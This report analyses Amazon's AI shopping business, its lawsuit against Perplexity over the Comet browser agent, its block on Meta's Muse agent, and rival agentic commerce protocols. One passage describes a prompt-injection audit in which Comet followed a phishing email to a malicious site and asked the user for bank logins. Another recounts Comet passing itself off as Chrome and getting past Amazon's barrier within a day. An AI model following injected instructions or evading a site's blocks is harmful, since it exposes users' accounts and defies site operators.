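If the assistant generates so many sales, one might expect Amazon's retail business to have grown faster since May 2026. Amazon reports this business as two segments, North America and International, which both include advertising. The table shows each segment's year-over-year growth. The International figures exclude currency effects, except in the second quarter of 2026, when those effects were very small.

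| Quarter | North America | International |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 10% | 11% |
| Q1 2026 | 12% | 11% |
| Q2 2026 | 16% | 15% |
| Q3 2026 | 6% | 8% |

Prime Day's move explains most of the apparent jump in sales when the assistant launched and the slump soon after, as it did with advertising revenue. Amazon said the move reduced its total third-quarter growth by 4 percentage points. Cloud computing has no Prime Day, so the whole loss falls on retail, where it amounts to nearly 5 points. Adding those points back raises third-quarter retail growth from 6 to about 11 percent.

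Retail sales for the second and third quarters combined were $314 billion in 2026 and about $284 billion in 2025. This 11 percent increase is also about the same as the growth before the launch. In the first quarter, when the assistant was still Rufus, Amazon (2026) had already reported that the number of items sold was growing by 15 percent, the fastest rate since the end of the covid lockdowns.

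Steady growth doesn't refute Amazon's estimate, because even if the estimate is right, the assistant's contribution would be hard to detect. Extra sales of $12 billion a year are $3 billion a quarter, about 2 percent of retail sales. By Amazon's count, Rufus was already adding sales in 2025, so only an increase in its contribution would raise the growth rate. If that contribution doubled from $10 billion to $20 billion a year, retail growth would rise by less than 2 percentage points. Faster delivery, price changes or the grocery business could offset or produce a change of that size. Growth might also have slowed to 9 percent without the assistant, and the company's accounts wouldn't show that.

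The totals make it unlikely that the assistant caused its users to spend 50 percent more per order, without ordering less often, while their share of orders rose from 10 to 30 percent in a year. This alone would have raised sales by almost 10 percent, leaving only 1 or 2 percent growth from everything else in North America, where sales had been growing by 10 percent before. Amazon hasn't published the share of orders that come from assistant users, so the same increase in spending per order could still fit the totals if that share were smaller.

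Total sales for the holiday quarter are unlikely to show how much the assistant adds. Amazon expects between $240 billion and $247 billion, according to ABC News' *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates, but posts solid sales gains* (2026). That $7 billion range is more than twice what Amazon estimates the assistant would add in a quarter.

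## Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over shopping agents

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI start-up whose web browser, Comet, has a built-in agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon won a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case is ongoing, but it was thrown out in August 2026 by a federal appeals court. It was the first such court to decide how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, applies to an AI agent, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The lawsuit continues, and in September Amazon accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

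### How Comet shops

Comet runs on the user's computer and displays web pages as Google Chrome does. Its agent, the Assistant, is optional. When a user who is logged in to Amazon tells the Assistant to buy a pack of coffee filters, the purchase involves the user's computer, Amazon's computers and Perplexity's.

1. Comet requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it, as any browser would.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, along with the user's request.
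3. An AI model on Perplexity's servers works out the next step, such as typing "coffee filters" into the search box, and sends instructions back to the user's computer.
4. The Assistant carries out the step in the browser, which then requests the next page from Amazon.

The cycle repeats until the order is complete. On this account, Amazon's servers exchange data only with the user's computer, never with Perplexity's. The appeals court took its clearest description of the process from the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group EFF, the browser maker Mozilla and three other organisations filed in support of Perplexity. According to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026), the judges thought this description consistent with what both companies had told them.

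In a blog post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity says that Comet stores Amazon passwords only on the user's device. That doesn't keep all of a customer's information private, because a screenshot of a checkout page would normally include their name and address.

Amazon says that Comet identified itself to websites with Google Chrome's user agent, so Amazon could not tell from the user agent whether a person or the Assistant was shopping. Amazon wanted the Assistant to have a separate user agent, which would have let Amazon block it without blocking people who use Comet as an ordinary browser. Perplexity declined to provide one.

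### Warnings before the lawsuit

The two companies had argued about shopping agents a year earlier. In November 2024, a Perplexity feature called "Buy with Pro" placed customers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, some with Prime memberships. Amazon objected that this broke Prime's terms and could make it hard for customers to return purchases. According to Amazon, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep AI agents out of the store unless the companies reached a deal.

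Amazon noticed Comet's agent in its store in the summer of 2025. In early August it told Dmitry Shevelenko, Perplexity's chief business officer, that agents had to identify themselves, and Perplexity refused. On August 19, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet's agent out of customers' accounts. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a new version of Comet that got past it, according to the complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon complained twice in September to Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive. On October 2, Perplexity made Comet widely available.

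In an October 31 letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) gave Srinivas until 5 p.m. on November 3 to agree that Comet would identify its agent and stop evading Amazon's barriers. Perplexity responded on November 4 in a blog post accusing Amazon of bullying. Amazon sued that week in federal court in San Francisco under the CFAA and a similar California law, seeking damages and an order to keep the agent out. According to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), Amazon calls Perplexity a trespasser in the complaint and argues that using "code rather than a lockpick" makes no legal difference.

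### Amazon's case and Perplexity's

Amazon's best argument is that it owns the store and told Perplexity several times to keep its agent out. When that failed, Amazon built a barrier, but Perplexity disguised the agent and got around it. This argument doesn't depend on how well Comet shops. In its public statement, Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which it said let restaurants and airlines decide whether to take part.

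Amazon also argues that Comet puts customers' data at risk. Kaba cited press reports from August and October 2025 that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message and the AI model follows them as if they came from the user. In one security audit, Comet read an obvious phishing email, visited the malicious site and prompted its user for bank login details. An agent with this weakness could do harm inside an Amazon account with stored cards. But the reports describe tests of Comet in general, and one of the auditors, Brave, makes a competing browser. Kaba's letter does not identify any Amazon customer who lost data or money.

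The complaint about shopping quality is weaker. Kaba wrote that Comet might not pick the best price or delivery method, and that it didn't offer to add a product to a delivery already on its way. The person who asked for coffee filters might not care, and could go back to shopping without Comet if the results were poor.

Perplexity's best argument is that customers have every right to shop on Amazon and may get help doing so. Its blog post, quoted by CX Dive, accused Amazon of rejecting people's right "to have an assistant or an employee acting on your behalf". In court, Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and card details at checkout. Nobody would say that Apple is accessing Amazon's store when Safari does this. Amazon replied that the Assistant does far more than display pages and fill in forms, and that Perplexity had said it behaves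 like an efficient human shopper.

Perplexity also argued in its appeal that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads, according to Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*. Amazon does lose advertising when software does the browsing, and its own Buy for Me agent shops on other retailers' websites. But a shop can be entitled to make a rule even if its reason is selfish. The right to use an assistant also doesn't explain why it should pass as an ordinary browser, except that Amazon would otherwise have blocked it.

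### An injunction that never took effect

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had entered customers' Amazon accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. In her view, Amazon's refusal outweighed the customers' consent.

The order was due to take effect on March 17, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, put it on hold before then, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The injunction never kept Comet out of Amazon, though some later accounts say it did.

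Three judges heard the appeal in Seattle on June 11. Perplexity's position was that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users of the Comet browser", as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026). According to a news report on Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung said that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy" and suggested that the user might instead be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers.

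### Who enters Amazon's computers

On August 4, the panel ruled for Perplexity in an opinion by Judge Milan D. Smith Jr. To win a civil claim of this kind under the CFAA, Amazon has to prove that Perplexity

- intentionally accessed a computer,
- did so without authorization or beyond what it was authorized to do,
- obtained information from a protected computer, a term that covers most computers connected to the internet, and
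- caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

The court decided the appeal on the first item. It used the Supreme Court's definition from *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which "access" means entering a computer system or a part of one, such as a folder or database. When Comet shops, Perplexity's servers receive screenshots of Amazon's pages and send back instructions, but the user's computer makes every contact with Amazon. The court therefore concluded that Perplexity does not enter Amazon's computers directly.

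Amazon also argued that Perplexity itself was accessing customers' accounts, because its servers directed what the Assistant did there. The court rejected this too. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which the judges took to mean a person. They called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and held that the customer is the person using it.

The legal definition of "whoever" that the court cited includes companies, so Perplexity is a "person" as well, and the word alone doesn't settle whether the user or Perplexity accessed Amazon (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). If the Assistant is a tool, someone else must be responsible for what it does, but it takes direction from both the user and Perplexity. The court chose the user because the user sets the task and the user's computer contacts Amazon.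 Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article on his blog, expects courts to look closely at how much an agent's maker does. He wrote that the law will treat a company as the one acting if it crosses "some undefined and currently invisible line".

The judges were also cautious because the CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for civil lawsuits. Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had broken into Amazon's computers, customers who asked the Assistant to shop might have helped it commit a crime. The court thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to expose them to prosecution under a law against hacking.

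### The precedent Amazon relied on

Amazon's main precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures ran a website that brought people's social media accounts together, and its users willingly shared their Facebook logins. Facebook sent the company a cease-and-desist letter and tried to block it, but the company carried on. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the court held the users' permission was not enough once Facebook had refused. Against Perplexity, Kaba quoted the opinion's line that "technological gamesmanship" is no excuse after such a refusal.

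Chesney based her injunction on the 2016 Power Ventures case, which has obvious similarities, but the appeals court found two differences. First, the 2016 opinion was mostly about authorization, and the judges had simply assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers. Second, Power Ventures' own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's computer, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

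The judges also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 lower-court decision about a browser extension that collected data from Facebook pages. Perplexity's Comet browser falls between the two cases.

| | What the software did | Whose computers contacted the website | Result under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power Ventures | Caused messages to go out on Facebook | Power Ventures' | Unauthorized access |
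| BrandTotal's extension | Collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user | The user's | No access by BrandTotal |
| Comet's Assistant | Reads pages, clicks and buys | The user's | Access by the user, on a preliminary view |

The court acknowledged that the Assistant is much more active than BrandTotal's extension, but Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) concludes that the route the data took was decisive.

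Under this approach, Amazon's best evidence hardly mattered. The warnings, the false Chrome label and the 24-hour workaround help prove that Perplexity lacked authorization, but under the CFAA that matters only if Perplexity accessed Amazon's computers. *Power Ventures* remains good law, so a company still runs a serious risk of liability if its own servers log in to customers' accounts after a retailer has refused permission.

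### The California claim

Amazon's other claim was under California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), which defines access more broadly to include "causing input to" the logical, arithmetical or memory functions of a computer. The law forbids knowingly causing access without permission. Amazon's computers clearly receive input when the Assistant types "coffee filters" into Amazon's search box.

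The appeals court accepted that the definition may be broader, but held that the law still applies to the person who accesses the computer or causes the access. Because the judges had already decided that this person was the user, they wrote that the two claims "rise and fall together".

This part of the ruling is easier to dispute. Perplexity's servers may not enter Amazon's store, but they select the individual clicks and could reasonably be said to cause them. The court's reasoning holds only if the customer's original request counts as the cause of everything that follows. Perplexity had argued in May that building a browser and responding automatically to users' prompts did not amount to intentional access, according to MLex's *Perplexity says Amazon's case over AI agent a misfit* (2026). California's courts have the final say on the meaning of the state's law and could interpret it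 differently.

### Weak evidence of harm

To get a preliminary injunction, Amazon also had to show that it would probably suffer harm that money could not repair, that this harm outweighed the harm an injunction would do to Perplexity, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. The appeals court ruled against Amazon on all three.

The judges considered a worse shopping experience a rather abstract harm. They reasoned that a customer who gets the wrong product from Amazon may blame Amazon, but one who chooses to use the Assistant will blame the Assistant. This is plausible for a bad choice of coffee filters but less convincing for a missed delivery or a difficult return, because the customer is likely to contact Amazon first.

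Amazon had also submitted little evidence that Comet created security risks for it. Bristows' *Agentic AI* questions whether the judges would have taken the risk more seriously if the hearing had come after OpenAI agents' well-publicised hack of the AI company Hugging Face. The hack did not involve Comet, and Amazon can still present more evidence about Comet before a final judgment.

On the public interest, the judges wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Amazon said it disagreed and remained confident in its case.

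### What Amazon can still do under its own terms

The appeals court kept its ruling narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the judges wrote. They left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, including under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as trespass. In a footnote, they added that Amazon can still regulate access to its site through terms of service for its users. Amazon used those terms in September when it blocked Meta's Muse agent.

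The footnote helps Amazon more against its customers than against Perplexity. The agent rules in Amazon's Conditions of Use apply to users who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", as IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out. Customers agreed to these conditions when they opened their accounts, but Perplexity did not agree to them merely by making a browser. To use the conditions against Perplexity, Amazon would need some other link to the company. It might argue that Perplexity knowingly led customers to break their contracts, a tort called interference with contract. It might also point to the accounts that Perplexity managed in 2024, if the company accepted the conditions when it opened them.

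An earlier Ninth Circuit case shows how much contract claims can matter. The data company hiQ Labs copied public profiles from LinkedIn, and in 2022 the court held that copying public data was not access without authorization under the CFAA. When the case returned to the lower court, however, the judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban, according to Ropes & Gray. But hiQ had a contract with LinkedIn and had used fake profiles, so LinkedIn did not have the difficulty that Amazon has with Perplexity.

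Goldman sees drawbacks either way. If courts readily enforce every website's terms, people could get into legal trouble for ordinary browsing because they didn't check whether a site allowed their tool. But Amazon clearly stated that it didn't want this agent in its store, and a site's owner needs some legal means to keep out hostile software. Suing customers would be unattractive for Amazon anyway, since it wants to keep them.

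### The amended complaint

On August 18, Amazon petitioned the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the panel's decision, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). That ended the Ninth Circuit appeal over the preliminary injunction, but not the lawsuit. The panel had judged only how likely Amazon was to win on the evidence so far, and had sent the case back to the lower court.

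Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. Constantin reported that it accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The complaint also relies on contract law, which the appeals court had left open.

The accusation about the servers could matter a great deal because the August ruling depends on what those servers do. If Amazon can prove that they contacted its store directly, the court would lose its main reason for treating the user as the only one who accessed Amazon. The case would then look more like *Power Ventures*, and Amazon's warnings and the workaround would be relevant again. Cooley also notes that Perplexity might be liable if it had more control over the agent than the judges believed.

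Amazon might need to show more than some direct contact from Perplexity's servers. If the servers had only opened public product pages, for example to check prices, Perplexity could rely on the hiQ decision about public data. Evidence that they had opened pages inside a customer's account, such as the order history or checkout, would be much more damaging. Website logs could help settle this, since they can record the internet address behind each request. A request from the customer's home connection would fit Perplexity's version of events, but Perplexity would need to explain one from its own data centre.

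The appeals court thought the description of Comet in the EFF's brief matched what both companies had told it, so Perplexity's lawyers can also ask why Amazon did not dispute that description earlier. Amazon could reply that it could not see inside Perplexity's servers at the time, which would be a good answer if its evidence is new.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the amended complaint, and no injunction prevents Comet's users from having the Assistant buy products on Amazon. Amazon can still build another technical barrier, and it could seek a new injunction if its evidence about the servers proves sound.

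## Amazon's block on Meta's Muse agent

On September 20, 2026, Amazon began blocking Muse, the personal AI agent that Meta had released that month, from its store. It did so without going to court, the day before it filed its amended complaint against Perplexity. By late November, Amazon and Meta were negotiating over whether to let Muse back in.

### How Muse shops

Meta launched Muse on September 8. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that it was available only to people aged 18 and over in the United States. Users message it in WhatsApp or in its own app, and it can send emails, book travel or work for months on a goal such as setting up a business. By October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up the app, according to *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026).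 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that shopping is its most common use.

Muse runs in Meta's cloud, whereas Perplexity's Comet runs on the customer's own computer. Each Muse user gets a virtual machine (a separate computer created by software in a data centre) with its own browser, and Muse can keep working there after the user closes the app.

Neither company appears to have published an account of a Muse order on Amazon, but Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes how the agent works in general. Suppose a customer asks it to find a stroller on Amazon for under $200. The order would probably go like this:

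1. Muse opens Amazon's website in the browser on its virtual machine.
2. The customer types their Amazon password into that browser, or Muse uses a login it already has. The machine keeps the password in secure storage, where Muse can use it without seeing it.
3. Muse searches for strollers, compares them and puts one in the cart. A second agent, called the Sentinel, runs on the same machine and has to approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet.
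4. Muse asks the customer to approve the purchase and then pays. It can use Link, a service of the payments company Stripe, which creates a card number that works only once.

### The request, the refusal and the notice

Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and Meta declined. Amazon may have asked more than once, since MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026) mentions "requests". Amazon started blocking Muse on the evening of Sunday, September 20, and *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported the block that night.

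Customers who sent Muse to Amazon got a pop-up notice, which *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* (Kitson, 2026) describes as automatic. It read, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use," and reminded customers that they had agreed to those conditions. They could still buy from Amazon themselves, but not through Muse.

As in the Perplexity dispute, Amazon said that outside agents should operate openly and respect a shop's decision not to take part. Constantin reported that Meta did not respond to requests for comment from Bloomberg, Business Insider and GeekWire. Meta's side of the argument therefore has to come from what it published at the launch.

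### Amazon's reasons and Meta's reply

Amazon gave several more specific reasons to GeekWire and Business Insider.

| Amazon's objection | What Meta said at the launch |
|---|---|
| Meta never told it that Muse would enter the store | Muse can buy things "across the internet"; Meta did not name Amazon |
| Muse does not identify itself while browsing | Nothing |
| Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details | The virtual machine stores them, but Muse has "no visibility" into passwords or payment methods |
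| Muse scrapes data from customers' accounts | Meta's advertising systems do not get conversations or data from the virtual machine |
| Muse shows people products that ignore their shopping history | Muse remembers what matters to each person |

Amazon and Meta can both be right about passwords, although their statements seem to conflict and TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) presents them that way. Amazon objects that a password for its store ends up on someone else's computer, and Meta's description confirms this. Meta replies that the AI model never receives the password. This is a useful protection, because a malicious web page can't make the model reveal a password it doesn't have. But Meta, or a thief who broke into its systems, might still be able to access the stored password.

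In the launch announcement, Meta promised a "Confidential VM" for later in the year, which would encrypt the whole machine with a key that only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it". This suggests that the first version of Muse does not absolutely guarantee that Meta can't access the machine.

The accusation of scraping is harder to assess, partly because any agent has to read account pages to shop. To check whether a stroller will arrive by Friday, Muse has to load a page that probably includes the customer's address. The main concern is what happens to that page afterwards. Meta says it won't share the page with its advertising systems, but it may train AI models on users' interactions with Muse unless they opt out. Meta did not specify in the announcement whether those interactions include the pages Muse reads on a shop's website.

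Amazon's argument about shopping history is its weakest. If Muse is signed in to the customer's account, it presumably gets the same personalised pages as the customer. Muse may choose a product Amazon would not have ranked first, but that could be because the customer told Muse something Amazon doesn't know.

Nobody appears to have published an independent inspection of how Muse stores passwords or what it keeps from the pages it visits. Anyone who runs a website could easily test whether Muse identifies itself by sending it to the site and checking the user agent in the logs. Amazon's block shows that Amazon can recognise Muse somehow, but not that Muse identifies itself.

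### Contract terms, robots.txt and technical blocking

Amazon has three means of refusing an agent, and only one of them can physically stop it.

| Means | Whom it addresses | What happens if they ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions of Use | Customers | The customer breaks a contract |
| The robots.txt file | Operators of crawlers and other bots | Nothing, unless Amazon takes further steps |
| Technical blocking | Any visitor that Amazon's software recognises | The visitor doesn't get the page |

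The pop-up notice is based on Amazon's Conditions of Use. In November 2025, when Amazon was threatening Perplexity, the conditions already banned "any use of data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*. They also banned the use of account information "for the benefit of any third party". Neither clause clearly covers an agent that buys a stroller, because the agent gathers data to make a purchase and the account holder is the one who benefits. Engadget noted that whether the clauses apply depends on how one defines the terms.

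The current conditions are clearer because they include rules for agents. FashionUnited reported that from March 4, 2026, all AI agents would have to identify themselves to get data from Amazon's site. Amazon's separate contract with its sellers gained an Agent Policy on the same date, according to Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026*. That policy binds sellers, but not shoppers who use Muse to buy from them.

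Most large websites have a public text file called robots.txt, which names bots and lists the parts of the site each one should avoid. A crawler, which is a program that collects web pages automatically, is supposed to read the file first and obey it. But eMarketer's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out that the file isn't legally binding and bots can ignore it.

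Amazon has added AI companies to its file in stages. PPC Land reported that Amazon barred GPTBot, which collects pages to train OpenAI's models, within two weeks of OpenAI announcing the crawler in August 2023. In August 2025, Amazon added six more AI crawlers, including ones from Meta, Google, Huawei and Mistral, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025). Juozas Kaziukėnas, the analyst who spotted the change, thought Amazon was trying to stop these companies from training models on its data, but was too late because they had already collected it. Walmart and eBay had not made a similar change when Modern Retail checked their files.

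Amazon also restricted bots used for purposes other than training. PPC Land lists Project Mariner, a Google agent that operates a web browser, among the bots restricted that August. In November 2025, Amazon restricted two OpenAI bots that fetch pages for people using ChatGPT. One looks up live information when someone asks a question, and the other supplies OpenAI's search engine. According to OpenAI research cited by Modern Retail (2025), the two bots help answer around 50 million shopping queries a day, such as requests for a laptop under $1,000.

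These measures would not have kept Muse out. The rule against Meta's crawler names a different program, and name-based rules can't block Muse because it doesn't identify itself.

That left technical blocking. A website's software can turn visitors away based on their user agent, their internet address or behaviour that looks automated, such as filling in a form faster than a person could type. Amazon has not disclosed how it recognises Muse, but the agent's design may make this easier. Comet's requests to Amazon come from customers' homes and look much like anyone else's, and Perplexity got around Amazon's barrier within a day. Muse's requests start in a data centre, unlike most shoppers' requests. If they also leave from there, Amazon could identify them by their internet addresses, and Meta would have to disguise their origin to get past the block.

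### The report about Google and OpenAI

TechSpot reported in a September 25 headline that Amazon "plans to block Google and OpenAI's" agents too. TechSpot wrote in the article that Amazon was "actively working" to do so, but named no source for this. The Amazon statement it quoted was the general one about outside agents operating openly.

The reported plan is therefore unconfirmed, and the report is out of date in one respect, because Amazon had already disallowed several Google and OpenAI bots in its robots.txt file in 2025. TechRadar's *Amazon blocks ChatGPT's new shopping agent* described the effect on ChatGPT's shopping research that November. A notice like the one for Muse, which stops an agent while it is shopping for a signed-in customer, would be new for Google or OpenAI, and Amazon does not seem to have announced one.

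### Why the August ruling did not prevent the block

Seven weeks before the block, a federal appeals court had lifted the injunction against Perplexity. The court considered only Amazon's claims under computer-hacking laws. It did not order Amazon to let any agent in, and it left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), lawyers who advise retailers, called the decision a guidepost for "assessing available legal responses" to agents. Amazon doesn't need a court order to show a pop-up notice. To force Amazon to remove it, Meta would have to sue and find a law that obliges Amazon to serve Muse, and the August ruling did not create that obligation.

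The ruling may protect Meta less than it protects Perplexity. The judges relied on the fact that when Comet shops, the user's own computer makes every contact with Amazon. When Muse shops, a virtual machine in Meta's cloud does. Amazon could therefore argue that Meta is accessing Amazon's computers, as Power Ventures accessed Facebook's. Meta could answer that, apart from its location, each virtual machine is effectively one user's own computer, much like a rented one, and that the user still decides what it does. No court appears to have ruled on an agent built this way, and Amazon has little need to seek a ruling as long as the block works.

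### Whether a shop may refuse its customer's agent

The case for the customer starts with Amazon having already agreed to deal with them. They have an account and want to pay the listed price for a stroller. If a relative placed the order on their instructions, Amazon wouldn't know or mind. Perplexity made much the same argument for Comet.

Amazon responds by comparing Muse to food delivery apps, which restaurants can refuse to join. The comparison is imperfect, because a delivery app advertises the restaurant's food to the public, while Muse carries out one person's errand in that person's account. But Muse also differs from a relative shopping for a customer, because Meta runs the same software for millions of people. A fault in Muse could produce thousands of wrong orders in a day, and Amazon would have to deal with many of the returns. Meta also decides how Muse searches and what it recommends,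 so it has more influence over the purchase than a relative who is only following instructions.

The courts have not settled whether a customer's permission is enough for an AI agent to shop on Amazon. Judge Chesney sided with Amazon in March, but the appeals court threw out her order without having to decide that question.

Hacking law aside, American businesses are generally free to choose whom they deal with, although antitrust law can limit that freedom for a company that dominates its market. Amazon's legal position is therefore fairly strong, but its moral position is weaker because its own Buy for Me agent ordered from shops that had never agreed to take part. Those shops could ask Amazon to remove them, whereas Meta refused when Amazon made the same request. Amazon has behaved better than Meta in how it treats shops that object to its agent.

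### Talks between Amazon and Meta

As of November 25, the block was still in place and the companies were discussing a deal to connect Muse to Amazon's store. Herrera reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that they had met several times. It was unclear whether they would reach an agreement, which would probably need approval from both chief executives. Both companies declined to comment.

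The main issues were advertising and search results, not passwords. Amazon earned $68.6 billion from advertising in a year, nearly a tenth of its revenue, and an agent could skip the ads. Its executives also worried about the quality of the products Muse would find and about losing the company's direct relationship with customers.

This suggests that money mattered more to the block than Amazon's public statements indicated. The security concerns weren't necessarily a pretext, because the companies were also discussing how Muse would connect to the store. With an official connection, Muse could place orders without storing an Amazon password, and Amazon would know when Muse was shopping. Those problems may be easier to solve than agreeing on who pays for ads that nobody sees. Jassy has said that Amazon might allow outside agents in return for a "fair exchange of value".

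Neither company appears to have sued the other over Muse, and no regulator seems to have taken a public interest in the block.

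## Rival shopping agents and Amazon's strategy

Walmart, Best Buy and Shopify, some of Amazon's biggest competitors, have agreed to work with Meta's agent, Muse, Herrera reported in October 2026. Many retailers also let customers start shopping in ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. These arrangements differ in who takes payment and who looks after the customer, and the best-known one from 2025 no longer exists.

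If a shopper wants an air fryer that Amazon, Walmart and Target all sell for about $90, what happens next depends on which assistant the shopper asks.

### What a commerce protocol does

An agent that has no arrangement with a shop has to read pages made for people and click through the checkout, as Comet does. A commerce protocol is a shared set of rules for messages between agents and shops, which lets their computers deal with each other directly.

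For the air fryer, the agent might request the price and stock status from Target's computers. It then sends a delivery address and gets back the total with tax and shipping. Once the shopper approves, it sends the payment details and receives an order number. The protocol sets a standard name for each piece of information, so the agent doesn't have to work out which of three prices on a page is the current one.

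Sharing a protocol also saves work. If five agents and 1,000 shops connected separately, they would need to build 5,000 connections. With one protocol, each agent and each shop builds its side once, for a total of 1,005 implementations.

ChatGPT uses OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol and Google uses its own Universal Commerce Protocol, so some of that saving is lost. Google announced its protocol in January 2026 and developed it with partners including Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair and Target, according to Search Engine Land. Target and Wayfair also send product information to ChatGPT through OpenAI's protocol. Each retailer decides whether to connect, so neither protocol gives an agent the right to shop at any particular store.

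### ChatGPT's checkout, withdrawn and partly replaced

In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy products without leaving ChatGPT. The retailer shipped the goods and handled returns and customer support (Modern Retail, *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout*, 2026). It also paid OpenAI a "small fee" (Value Added Resource, *OpenAI Hits Pause on “Buy in ChatGPT”*). Etsy and Shopify were the first partners, and Walmart soon followed.

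OpenAI dropped Instant Checkout in March 2026. The company said in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that the first version had not been flexible enough and that merchants would use their own checkouts instead. Others gave blunter explanations. eMarketer's *Walmart launches ChatGPT app, powered by Sparky* reported that Walmart's customers had completed purchases in ChatGPT only about a third as often as when they clicked through to Walmart's website. A commentator in Bizibl's *ChatGPT Retreats from Checkout* blamed product data, which she said was too messy for an agent to automate purchases without risking errors.

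ChatGPT then became mainly a place to research products. Retailers send it their catalogues and promotions, and it compares products side by side. A shopper who chooses Target's air fryer pays for it on Target's site. On November 10, OpenAI added Business Agents, which answer questions about a company's products, and a tool for businesses to manage their ChatGPT profiles, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026).

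Three days later, OpenAI returned to payments with ChatGPT Wallet. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Wallet lets its AI agents shop without seeing your card* (2026) describes how it works with "dots", OpenAI's personal agents:

1. The customer adds a card to the wallet once.
2. The agent finds the air fryer and fills the cart. The customer checks the item, the total and the card, and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan.
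3. The card network issues a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. The agent pays with this, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card number.
4. The shop sends the air fryer and handles any return. The customer keeps the card's rewards and its protection in disputes.

OpenAI takes no share of these purchases for now. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) stresses that businesses can accept the payments with their existing systems. Instant Checkout worked only in shops that had joined, whereas an agent with a substitute card can in principle buy from any shop that takes cards. Retailers that don't want these agents have to block them, as Amazon does. United Airlines announced in the same week that it would stop agents from booking tickets. Fraud software may also reject legitimate purchases because a program made them, so OpenAI published advice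 for businesses on letting its agents through.

Wallet is still limited to adults in the United States who subscribe to ChatGPT Pro, and they have to approve every purchase. OpenAI expects that people will eventually set a spending limit and leave the rest to the agent, much as Amazon's customers already can with Auto Buy.

### Google's cart for many shops

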